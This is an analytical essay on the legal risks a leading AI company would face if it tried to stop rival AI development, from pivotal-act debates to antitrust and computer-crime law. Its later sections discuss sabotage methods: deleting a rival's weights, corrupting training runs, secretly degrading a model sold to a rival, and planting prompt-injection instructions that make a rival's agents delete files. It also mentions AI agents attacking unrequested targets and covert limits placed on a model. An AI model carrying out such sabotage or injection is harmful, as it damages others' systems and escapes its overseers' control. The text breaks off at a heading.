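# Legal exposure of a private company that acts to halt rival AI development

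## What stopping a rival would involve, and which laws apply

A company that tries to halt its rivals' AI development risks criminal charges against itself and its staff, lawsuits from rivals and customers, orders from regulators, and claims by its own shareholders. The size of the risk depends mostly on the methods it uses. A company may lawfully put a competitor out of business by building a better model, but breaking into the competitor's servers is a crime even if it delays the work only briefly. These risks matter because some accounts of how the world could get safely through the arrival of very powerful AI have one leading company stop everyone else.

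Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. In the United States a handful of companies do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind) and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk runs. People in the field call these companies "labs". US federal law governs most of what they could do to one another. State law and the laws of the European Union, the United Kingdom and China matter where they would lead to a different result.

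### Why a leading company might want to stop the others

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats "competitive dynamics" as a risk in its own right because developers or states that race for advantage become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers concede that no lab can slow down alone.

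In the prisoner's dilemma in that title, two labs both think that going slowly would be safer. If only one slows, it loses customers, staff and influence, and the danger remains because the other lab still builds the system. So both keep going, although each would prefer that both slowed.

*Planning for extreme AI risks*, a plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, describes three options for a leader in this position. Magma can hand its research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy as its human staff, join a long coordinated pause, or drop out of the race and let others overtake it, which might at least make its warnings more credible. The pause is the plan's preferred option, but it requires others to agree, and in September 2026 that looked unlikely. In *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Axios quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as ruling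 out a pause because China would not join it. A company that is far enough ahead, and frightened enough, might then consider stopping its rivals itself.

In a lab-led exit, one leading company, rather than governments, ends the dangerous race in AI. The most drastic form is a pivotal act, a single action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Most proposals for ending the race put states in charge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for instance, examines an international halt and a US national project. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a post in a series by the research group Convergence Analysis, includes the idea of an exit without states. One of its scenarios is an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI system or AI-enhanced agency with the power to enforce a ban on further development. Several developers could set it up together, or the first to build such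 a system could impose the ban alone, "by force or through superintelligent diplomacy". The post compares imposing the ban alone to Bertrand Russell's suggestion, just after Hiroshima, that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to impose disarmament on other countries. Unlike the United States in 1945, a company is not a sovereign state with an army, and it has to answer to the courts of the country it works in.

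In other accounts, the leading company has a more limited role. Holden Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* also describes a hypothetical company called Magma, which here has a lead of six months to two years and fears that less careful developers will deploy dangerous systems. Magma makes deals with competitors, including mergers, and uses its own safe systems to reduce the danger from everyone else's. If that fails, it urges governments to suppress dangerous systems by military threat or cyberattack, but does not do so itself. Karnofsky takes the danger very seriously and assumes that Magma means well, yet he does not have it attack anyone.

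### Lab A, Lab B and Lab C

In a hypothetical case, Lab A is an American company with the best frontier models and about a year's lead. It has a board and outside investors, and it sells access to its models to thousands of businesses. Lab B is its nearest American rival, and Lab B's engineers use Lab A's coding model in their daily work. Lab C is a foreign rival with money and protection from its own government. Lab A's directors sincerely believe, perhaps wrongly, that Lab B or Lab C will soon build a system that nobody can control.

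Lab C might be a customer too, under false names. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said the labs did this for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### From better products to sabotage

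Some steps involve almost no action against the rival. *Stopping dangerous AI*, a draft that describes itself as unfinished, suggests that a lab publish less of its research, tighten its security and limit access to its models, so that less of its progress leaks to incautious developers. Lab A can also compete in ordinary ways, such as by offering better products. It can cut prices, perhaps below its own costs, until Lab B's investors lose confidence.

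Lab A can also refuse to supply Lab B, as some labs already do with rivals. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced a similar break with another coding tool, citing a lack of confidence that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service. Neither company presented its decision as a way to slow a rival's research. Lab A could take the same step for that purpose, and it would look much the same to outsiders.

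Buying the rival is more thorough, if Lab A can afford it. Shah and Kalia of Reuters reported that SpaceX paid $60 billion in stock for the startup behind Cursor, which makes coding tools, and a rival AI lab could cost more.

Other measures require cooperation between companies. Competing labs could agree on a coordinated slowdown, developing or releasing models more slowly. On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and the chair of Google DeepMind, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Separate endorsements are not necessarily an agreement. Whether the law should treat an actual agreement as ordinary safety cooperation was still in dispute in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce posed the question to contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Labs also work together against outsiders. OpenAI,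 Anthropic and Google share information to detect Chinese attempts at distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

Lab A could instead lobby the government to stop its rival. Anthropic has publicly backed export controls on China in the hope that democracies will hold "a commanding lead by 2028". Labs have also lobbied for permission to slow down together, asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration answered that the labs wanted protection from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

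These measures are all non-coercive, since they work through competition, contract, persuasion, courts or government. A coercive measure stops a rival by force, intrusion, threat or deception. The least visible kind is secretly degrading a service. For example, Lab A might keep selling its coding model to Lab B but make the answers worse, so that Lab B's engineers lose weeks to faults they cannot explain. Sabotage is more extreme. Lab A might break into Lab B's network, corrupt its training data, or destroy its stored weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Threats are the most extreme, such as a warning to Lab C's staff that something will happen to their data centre unless they stop.

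The order from mild to severe is only a rough guide to what is lawful. For example, a friendly agreement between competitors to hold back can be a felony even without coercion, and a price cut that puts Lab B out of business may be legal.

### Crimes, civil wrongs and regulatory breaches

A crime is a wrong against the public. A prosecutor brings the case, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. A civil wrong is a wrong against a particular party, who can sue for money or a court order and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A regulatory breach is a violation of rules that an agency administers, and the agency can order the company to stop and sometimes seek a financial penalty. One act can fall into more than one of these categories. If Lab A wrecks a training run on Lab B's machines, prosecutors can charge the people who did it and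 Lab B can sue over the same damage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime*, the main federal computer-crime statute gives victims a civil claim and sets criminal penalties that reach life imprisonment where intentional damage to a computer causes a death.

| Who brings the case | What kind of case | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Criminal charges; civil antitrust suits | Prison, fines, injunctions |
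| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Administrative complaints; suits in federal court | Orders to stop, injunctions, in some cases civil penalties or redress for consumers |
| State attorneys general | Federal antitrust suits for their residents or for the state as a buyer; cases under state law | Damages, injunctions, state penalties |
| Rivals | Antitrust, computer-damage and tort suits | Damages, injunctions |
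| Customers | Antitrust, contract and consumer-protection suits | Damages, injunctions |
| Shareholders | Suits against directors, often on the company's behalf | Damages, usually paid to the company; orders against an unlawful plan |

Antitrust law, the law against monopolies and agreements that restrain trade, involves nearly everyone in this table. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Statutes* gives the maximum prison term under the Sherman Act, the oldest federal antitrust law, as ten years. The maximum fine is $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, or twice the gain from the crime or twice the victims' loss if either is larger. A frontier lab's maximum fine could therefore be far more than $100 million. A conspiracy that cost its victims $5 billion, for example, would carry a maximum fine of $10 billion. When competitors collude, the department generally brings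 criminal charges only if their conduct is per se illegal, which means that antitrust law condemns it without inquiry into reasons or effects. Price fixing is the standard example.

Private plaintiffs are likelier opponents than prosecutors, since businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC. The law encourages these suits by awarding successful plaintiffs treble damages (three times the proven loss) and attorneys' fees, as LibreTexts' *Enforcement* notes. Private plaintiffs can also sue quickly. Six days after the lab leaders' statements of 12 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, and proposed to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,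 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Lab A could therefore be sued even if Lab B is content with the arrangement.

The laws behind these cases protect different things. According to the FTC, antitrust law protects the process of competition for the benefit of consumers. It gives a company no remedy merely for losing to a competitor. Computer-crime law protects people's control over their machines and data. Tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, protects people and businesses against wrongful harm to interests such as property, contracts and reputation. National-security law protects the state's control over sensitive exports, dealings with foreign powers and the use of force. Corporate law protects a company and its investors against directors who are disloyal or careless, or who knowingly break the law. Antitrust law is the most awkward for Lab A because it exists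 to preserve the rivalry that Lab A sees as the danger.

### Why an injunction can matter more than damages

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that defies one is in contempt of court. The U.S. Code's *Injunctive relief for private parties; exception; costs* (2024) allows any person or firm that faces loss from an antitrust violation to sue for an injunction before the loss happens. A court can also grant a preliminary injunction, which takes effect before the trial. The statute requires the plaintiff to show an immediate danger of irreparable loss and to post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the preliminary injunction turns out to be a mistake.

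Suppose Lab A has a year's lead and cuts off something Lab B needs. A preliminary injunction is dangerous to Lab A because it can come within weeks or months, while the lead still matters. A damages case could easily take several years. By then the race may be over, and if Lab A has won, it can probably pay even treble damages.

How much those months matter depends on whether a short lead can decide the race permanently. The belief that it can comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The book uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead big enough for world domination. An AI system might let its owner cripple an adversary's command systems, or might keep improving itself until nobody could catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's report for the research organization RAND, studies an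 economic version, in which a temporary lead compounds into dominance.

So far, technological leads have tended not to last. Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded, as a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* acknowledges. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a leader's progress often helps its competitors catch up, because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

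If leads compound, an early injunction may be the only civil remedy that takes effect in time. If leads erode, Lab A has to keep holding back its rivals for years, which is long enough for courts to also award damages, agencies to issue orders and prosecutors to bring cases.

Injunctions work best against open, ongoing conduct, such as a refusal to supply, a pending merger or a slowdown pact. They are much less useful against a single secret act, because Lab B cannot ask a court to forbid an intrusion it has not noticed, and no order can restore a ruined training run. Prison is probably the stronger deterrent to that kind of sabotage, since engineers must serve their own sentences even if the company pays their fines.

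## The main views on whether a company may stop its rivals

Some people sincerely believe that humanity will go extinct unless rival AI development is stopped, and a prison sentence is a weak deterrent for them. They have argued for years about whether a leading AI company should stop the others by force, mostly debating what would work and paying little attention to what is legal. Critics who doubt the companies' motives tend to start from monopoly law instead.

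### The argument for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, made the best-known case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human or greater abilities. Yudkowsky's premise is that a powerful enough AGI will kill everyone unless its builders have aligned it, or made it act as they intend, and that they must succeed on the first serious try.

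Yudkowsky argues that deciding not to build AGI would not work, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the biggest developers all held back, they would only postpone the problem, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Building a weak, harmless system would not work either, because it would not prevent another lab from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the leader has to use its AGI for something large enough to stop everyone else, while it has few or no competitors. He sees no gentle way to do this, since any system powerful enough would be dangerous to run.

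His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the processors that train and run AI models. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it to convey roughly how powerful the act would have to be. He also says that every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will take seriously in public. He does not discuss whether the act would be legal, but someone could easily conclude from his premises that a company should go ahead whatever the law says, because no fine or sentence can weigh much against acting if everyone dies otherwise.

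Yudkowsky also writes that he would accept an AGI that performed such a task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. A court would be judging a private company that had taken that risk on everyone else's behalf. Yudkowsky does not think anyone is on course to build an AGI that could do the task safely, so even by his own reasoning, no existing lab would be justified in trying.

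### Critch's case against planning one

Others held the view with fewer reservations. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch reports meeting at least a dozen people who sincerely said that labs with AGI should shut down the rest by force, "because otherwise it won't get done". Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that, if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the leading lab should therefore attack them.

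Force, for Critch, covers methods that "violate or threaten to violate private property or public communication norms". He gives four examples:

- hacking into competitors' systems and destroying their data
- sending out tiny robots to wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone
- generating mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means
- demonstrating some frightening capability and telling competitors to stop "or else"

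Unlike the other examples, the media campaign would probably be lawful in the United States if its content were true, so Critch's boundary does not quite match the boundary between legal and illegal conduct.

His main point is that the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. A lab that means to shut down all the others has to hire people who can live with a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world. As the lab grows, its staff know one another less well, and a new colleague with ordinary doubts starts to look like a possible defector. If the lab gets a powerful technology, the staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, which is a bad state of mind for running a dangerous system for the first time.

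Rivals learn that the lab is willing to invade their property, because people change jobs. They may then fear for their physical safety as well as their business, and they race harder and take more risks. Outside institutions, which would include governments, become reluctant to work with the lab. Critch thinks losing their cooperation is especially foolish because outside help is the alternative to force. Before a lab has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential people who didn't believe in them. Those people can then help regulate the technology.

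Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, for use against an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is building one recklessly. But he objects to AGI developers planning this, partly because a developer would use its own AGI to design or carry out the attack, and that AGI might be deceptive. The developer also faces a legal risk that Critch doesn't mention, because people who agree to commit a crime can be guilty of conspiracy even if they never complete it.

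One reader commented under Critch's post that almost everyone who talks about pivotal acts is imagining a world in which most organizations don't share their fears. The reader argued that telling such people the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if nobody can get the United Nations to care. The reader agreed with Critch about the downsides of advocating aggressive action, but wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Other defenders of pivotal acts pointed out that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its risks were far easier to understand than those of AI. They also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without showing that getting all the major governments to act together would be any easier.

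This complaint is fair, but acting alone would be hard. After the GPUs melt, governments would regard the company as an enemy and could rebuild the chip factories. To make the halt last, the company might have to hold off armies and, in effect, govern. Another reader doubted that a halt was needed, since a safe AGI might protect people through better defences and deterrence while other projects continued.

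Some defenders took the narrower position that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that finds itself able to perform one should do so. Lab A's directors could easily convince themselves of this. Critch's objection still partly applies, because rivals who know that a lab accepts this rule have much the same reason to fear it.

Events since 2022 give Critch's hope in outsiders some support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the ability of his company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws proved that AI now has strategic importance for nations. He also says that many policymakers have become more open to acting. But the defenders of pivotal acts think a worldwide halt is necessary, and policymakers' greater openness is still far short of that.

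### Leaving force to states

Yudkowsky has since made the clearest case for leaving force to states. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) was written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman. Yudkowsky concedes that all law ultimately rests on force, but argues that in a well-run state this force is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so people can learn the rules, obey them and be left alone. He considers private force worse, even for a good cause, because nobody can know how many sources of it there are or what each will punish.

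He also argues that private force would fail. A superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any human, would be as deadly if it came from a data centre in Iceland as from one in California, so a ban has to hold everywhere. If one AI company is ruined, others will buy the chips it would have bought. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people.

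Yudkowsky therefore wants a treaty to gather the specialized chips into a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. The signatories would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed, and to say so plainly in advance, since wars have started when one side misread another's warnings. He cites as precedent the effort to limit nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility. Many people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb.

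Yudkowsky's 2022 and 2026 positions are partly consistent. In 2022 he conceded that a complete worldwide halt would remove the deadline, and the treaty is an attempt to get close to one. His 2026 essay is mainly about attacks on individual people and companies, and he does not return to the case of a lab with an aligned AGI that could stop everyone at once. But he concludes that only universal, state-backed force solves the problem. This implies that it would be wrong for Lab A to break into Lab B's network, and also nearly useless because Lab C would carry on.

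A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always punish predictably and that private groups are always vigilantes. In the English Civil War, Parliament justified its use of force against Charles I by citing rules that the king had broken. The commenter's point seems right, but it helps a company less than a parliament, because Lab A represents no one except its investors and perhaps its stated mission. Lab B also never had a chance to learn Lab A's rules and comply with them.

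### Slowing the race by lawful means

Anthropic's leaders also reject private force, but they want much less than a halt. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition by lab employees. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors. The second is that a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

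Amodei proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that others can check its promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, and their governments to seek some coordination with authoritarian states. He calls some of the useful agreements between companies "legally challenging" and says they need government support. The challenge comes from antitrust law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that this law might prevent the labs from agreeing to a pause even if they could verify it.

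Until governments act, Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals mainly by example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

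Amodei explicitly says that a company should not have the final say. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for government to have the power to block dangerous models after independent testing, modeled on aviation safety, and cites the East India Company as a warning about firms that take on the powers of a state. He writes that AI may soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". His position fairly directly rules out a lab-led exit.

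Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree most about how much a short delay would help. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Yudkowsky thinks a short delay changes almost nothing. If Amodei is right, modest lawful steps are very valuable, but so is anything else that delays AI by a year, including sabotage. He therefore needs other reasons to rule out sabotage.

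### Safety as a pretext for monopoly

Anthropic's critics ask who would gain from slowing the AI race. Dave Karpf, who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, answers Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also argues that bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank, while the evaluators Anthropic invites have no such power behind them.

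Others worry less about sincerity than about effects. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so costly that makers of cheap generic drugs can never enter the market, a comparison meant to hold whatever his motives are. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, raised a related objection after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on the help it gave to frontier AI researchers. According to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, he argued that the top lab would keep using its best model for frontier research while it hampered others, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

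Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the hidden limits greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". His remark did not endorse that argument, but it explains why one covert measure can hurt every lab that asks for more freedom to cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and the Trump administration was just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao also want safety talks, however, and propose a way to structure them.

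Amodei can point to some evidence against the pretext argument. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The testing rules he proposes would also bind Anthropic, and they apply only above a certain amount of computing power, which should spare most small developers. But this evidence doesn't settle the objection, because a limit on the pace of development tends to keep the leader ahead even if it applies to everyone. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The strongest version of the pretext argument doesn't assume that the company is lying, since a sincere company can still end up with a monopoly and charge the same prices as an insincere one.

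### The legal questions behind the disagreement

If Lab A's directors order a break-in at Lab B, they must either persuade a court that preventing a catastrophe can excuse a crime or be ready to accept the punishment. Critch could fully share their fear and still say they had better options, such as showing their evidence to outsiders. That objection would also matter in court, because a necessity defence usually fails if the defendant had a lawful alternative.

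If the directors cut off Lab B's access or undercut its prices instead, they will say that they are competing hard and have a good reason to. Howard and the *Examiner* would see the start of a monopoly. The directors' liability depends on how far antitrust law lets companies go in competing, and on how much weight, if any, a judge gives to safety as a reason for excluding a rival.

The directors might also approach the U.S. government. Yudkowsky wants states to use force under public rules, but a government could try to have Lab A act for it, since Lab A has the best models and the engineers who understand them. Even if the government could carry out an intrusion with its own staff, an official's request or contract would not necessarily make an otherwise criminal intrusion by Lab A lawful.

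If Lab A stays within the law, how much time it can gain depends partly on what competition authorities will let it agree with Lab B. Even a long delay would satisfy Amodei much more readily than Yudkowsky, who would point out that Lab C had not agreed to anything.

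## Is sabotaging a rival's AI systems a crime?

Sabotaging a rival's AI systems is nearly always a federal crime in the United States if a person orders it and it involves breaking into the rival's computers. If Lab A's engineers enter Lab B's network without permission and destroy what they find, prosecutors can charge them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. Good intentions are not a defense, because the Act covers intentional damage whatever the motive. The law is less clear if Lab A never enters Lab B's systems, or if an AI agent does the damage without instructions.

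### What the hacking law forbids

Congress passed the Act in 1986. The Congressional Research Service describes it as filling "cracks and gaps" in other federal criminal laws, so a prosecutor may well combine it with several of them. The Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, mostly concerns protected computers. These include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. A training cluster that Lab B keeps off the internet probably counts too, since Lab B sells the resulting models across the country.

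Damage means any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Lab A damages Lab B's file by deleting it, scrambling it or stopping Lab B from opening it, even if Lab B has a backup. Loss means the victim's reasonable costs, such as the cost of investigating the attack and restoring the data. It includes lost revenue only if an interruption of service caused it.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term for a first offence |
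|---|---|---|
| Taking information | Intentional access without authorization, or beyond it, that obtains information | One year; five if the aim was commercial advantage, the access furthered another crime or civil wrong, or the information was worth over $5,000 |
| Intentional damage | Knowingly sending a program, information, code or command, and so intentionally causing damage without authorization | Ten years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise one; more if it seriously injures or kills someone |
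| Reckless damage | Intentional access without authorization that recklessly causes damage | Five years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise one |
| Damage by intrusion | Intentional access without authorization that causes damage and loss, even by accident | One year |
| Extortion | Threatening damage to a protected computer in order to extort money or another thing of value | Five years |

The harms listed in the U.S. Code include physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and losses of at least $5,000 within a year. A frontier lab would probably spend more than that on the first day of investigating a break-in, so Lab A's staff would likely face the longer prison sentences.

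A victim suing under the Act must usually show the same $5,000 loss and must file within two years of the attack or of discovering the damage. The Act exempts lawfully authorized work by police and intelligence agencies, but it does not exempt private companies, even when they are hacking back at an attacker.

### Why Van Buren matters less for damage

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. As the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, people who may obtain information for some purposes do not violate the Act by obtaining it for a forbidden one. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves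 Security Research from the CFAA* quotes the Court's test, a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" into whether the person can enter that part of the system. According to Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, the Court firmly rejected the broader reading that the Justice Department had pressed for years.

The ruling helps a defendant who copied files much more than one who destroyed them, because it interprets the phrase "exceeds authorized access", which does not appear in the damage offences. The intentional-damage offence requires that the defendant had no permission to cause the damage, but it does not require access.

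In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT manager who had deleted his employer's files before quitting argued that deleting files was part of his job. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because his general permission to manage the system did not include permission to harm it. The later decision in *Van Buren* doesn't affect that reasoning. But the other two damage offences do require access without authorization, so they probably don't cover an insider whose password still works.

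### Threatening damage to make a rival stop

Lab A might rely on threats alone, like the lab in Critch's example that tells competitors to stop "or else". If it threatens to wipe Lab B's servers unless Lab B hands over its code or some of its shares, it commits the extortion offence.

A demand that Lab B simply stop training fits the CFAA's extortion offence less well, because Lab A would receive nothing from Lab B. In *Scheidler v. National Organization for Women* (2003), the Supreme Court held that protesters who had disrupted abortion clinics had not committed extortion under another federal law, the Hobbs Act, because they had interfered with the clinics' property but had not obtained it. The CFAA uses the wider phrase "thing of value", and a court could decide that a competitor's withdrawal is valuable to the company that demands it.

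Lab A would be foolish to rely on this gap. Some states, including New York, punish coercion, which can include threatening property damage to keep people from doing something they have a right to do. A threat to injure Lab B's staff, if sent across state lines, is a federal crime even without a demand.

### Trade secrets, conspiracy and fines

If Lab A copies the weights before deleting them, it may also commit trade secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which the Congressional Research Service covers alongside the CFAA. Information is a trade secret if it has economic value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The unpublished weights of a frontier model should qualify easily.

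Prosecutors must show that the thief meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would hurt the owner. An individual can get ten years in prison. A company can face a fine of $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided. If the thief meant to benefit a foreign government, the maximum prison term rises to 15 years and prosecutors do not have to show an economic benefit.

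Lab A could argue that it sought no economic benefit because it took the weights only to lock them away. This argument has some merit, but a jury might be reluctant to accept it from a company that sells a competing model.

The directors could be guilty of conspiracy before anyone touches Lab B's network, once they have agreed on the attack and someone in the plot has taken a step towards it. The step can be innocent in itself, such as renting a server. The maximum sentence for conspiracy is five years. If the attack goes ahead, the director who ordered it is as guilty as the engineer who carried it out. The company is usually guilty too, because under federal law it is responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

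The ordinary maximum fine for a federal felony is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, which is a small sum for a frontier lab. But the alternative maximum for antitrust crimes, which is twice the gain or loss from the crime, applies to federal crimes generally, so ruining a $400 million training run could bring a fine of $800 million or more. Prosecutors would have to prove the loss to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and a judge can refuse to use this maximum if calculating the loss would complicate sentencing too much.

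### Deleted weights, a corrupted run, a bribe and spoiled data

Deleting Lab B's model weights after breaking in is the clearest case. Lab A's engineers send a command intending to destroy the data, without Lab B's permission. Backups might reduce the loss, but the deletion would still be damage, and a failed attempt would still be a crime. The trade-secret charge is weaker if nobody copied anything. The Economic Espionage Act mentions destroying secrets, but prosecutors would still have to show that Lab A meant to turn the secret to someone's economic benefit.

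Corrupting a training run through an intrusion is just as clearly a crime, since damage includes impairing the integrity of data. It is harder to prove because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so prosecutors would need evidence that tampering caused the fault. The cost of restoring a half-trained model should count as loss under the Act, but Lab B's months of delay may not, unless the attack interrupted a service. This distinction hardly matters to the criminal case, because the loss threshold is only $5,000.

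Lab A could also interfere through the coding model it sells to Lab B. If Lab A makes the model write code that destroys Lab B's data, it has probably committed intentional damage even though it never broke into Lab B's systems, because Lab B's agreement to use the model is not permission to destroy its data. If the model only gives worse answers, the damage offence probably does not apply, because Lab B's data remains intact. But if Lab A lies about the quality of the service to keep Lab B paying, prosecutors could consider wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

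Bribing an insider is also a crime, but the charge depends on what the insider does. An employee who deletes the weights commits intentional damage, as the manager in *Thomas* did, and Lab A is guilty too. An employee who copies weights they are allowed to access at work probably does not violate the CFAA after *Van Buren*, but can still be guilty of stealing trade secrets. If Lab A pays the employee only to work slowly, neither the CFAA nor trade secret law fits well. The payment may still be commercial bribery, which is a crime in California and many other states, and the federal Travel Act can apply when someone uses interstate travel or communications to pay such a bribe. Hiring the same person openly is usually legal if they don't take Lab B's secrets with them.

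It is less clear whether publishing material meant to spoil data that others collect is a crime. Suppose Lab A fills its own public website with misleading text, hoping that Lab B will gather it and train on it. Lab A has not entered Lab B's computers. Tech Policy Lab's *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* describes the basic idea of hacking as breaking in past a security protocol, and adds that case law does not treat every odd trick as a break-in.

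That helps Lab A but doesn't settle the matter, because the intentional-damage offence doesn't require a break-in. A prosecutor could argue that Lab A knowingly caused information to reach Lab B's computers and intended it to impair a model there. Lab A would reply that Lab B chose to collect the text, that Lab B's copy matches the original exactly, and that publishing it is protected speech. Lab A probably has the better argument if the material is only bad training data. Artists already alter their own images so that models trained on them learn badly, and it would be a stretch to say they are all committing computer crimes.

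Lab A's position is much weaker if the published material makes Lab B's systems do something destructive. Lawfare discusses prompt injection, in which someone writes an input designed to get an AI system past its restrictions. Some forms of it may be acceptable as speech or security research, but the consequences could be dire if it produces malicious code that is ready to run. If Lab A hid instructions in a web page to make Lab B's agents delete their own files, a court would probably treat that much like sending destructive code directly.

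### When an AI agent does the damage

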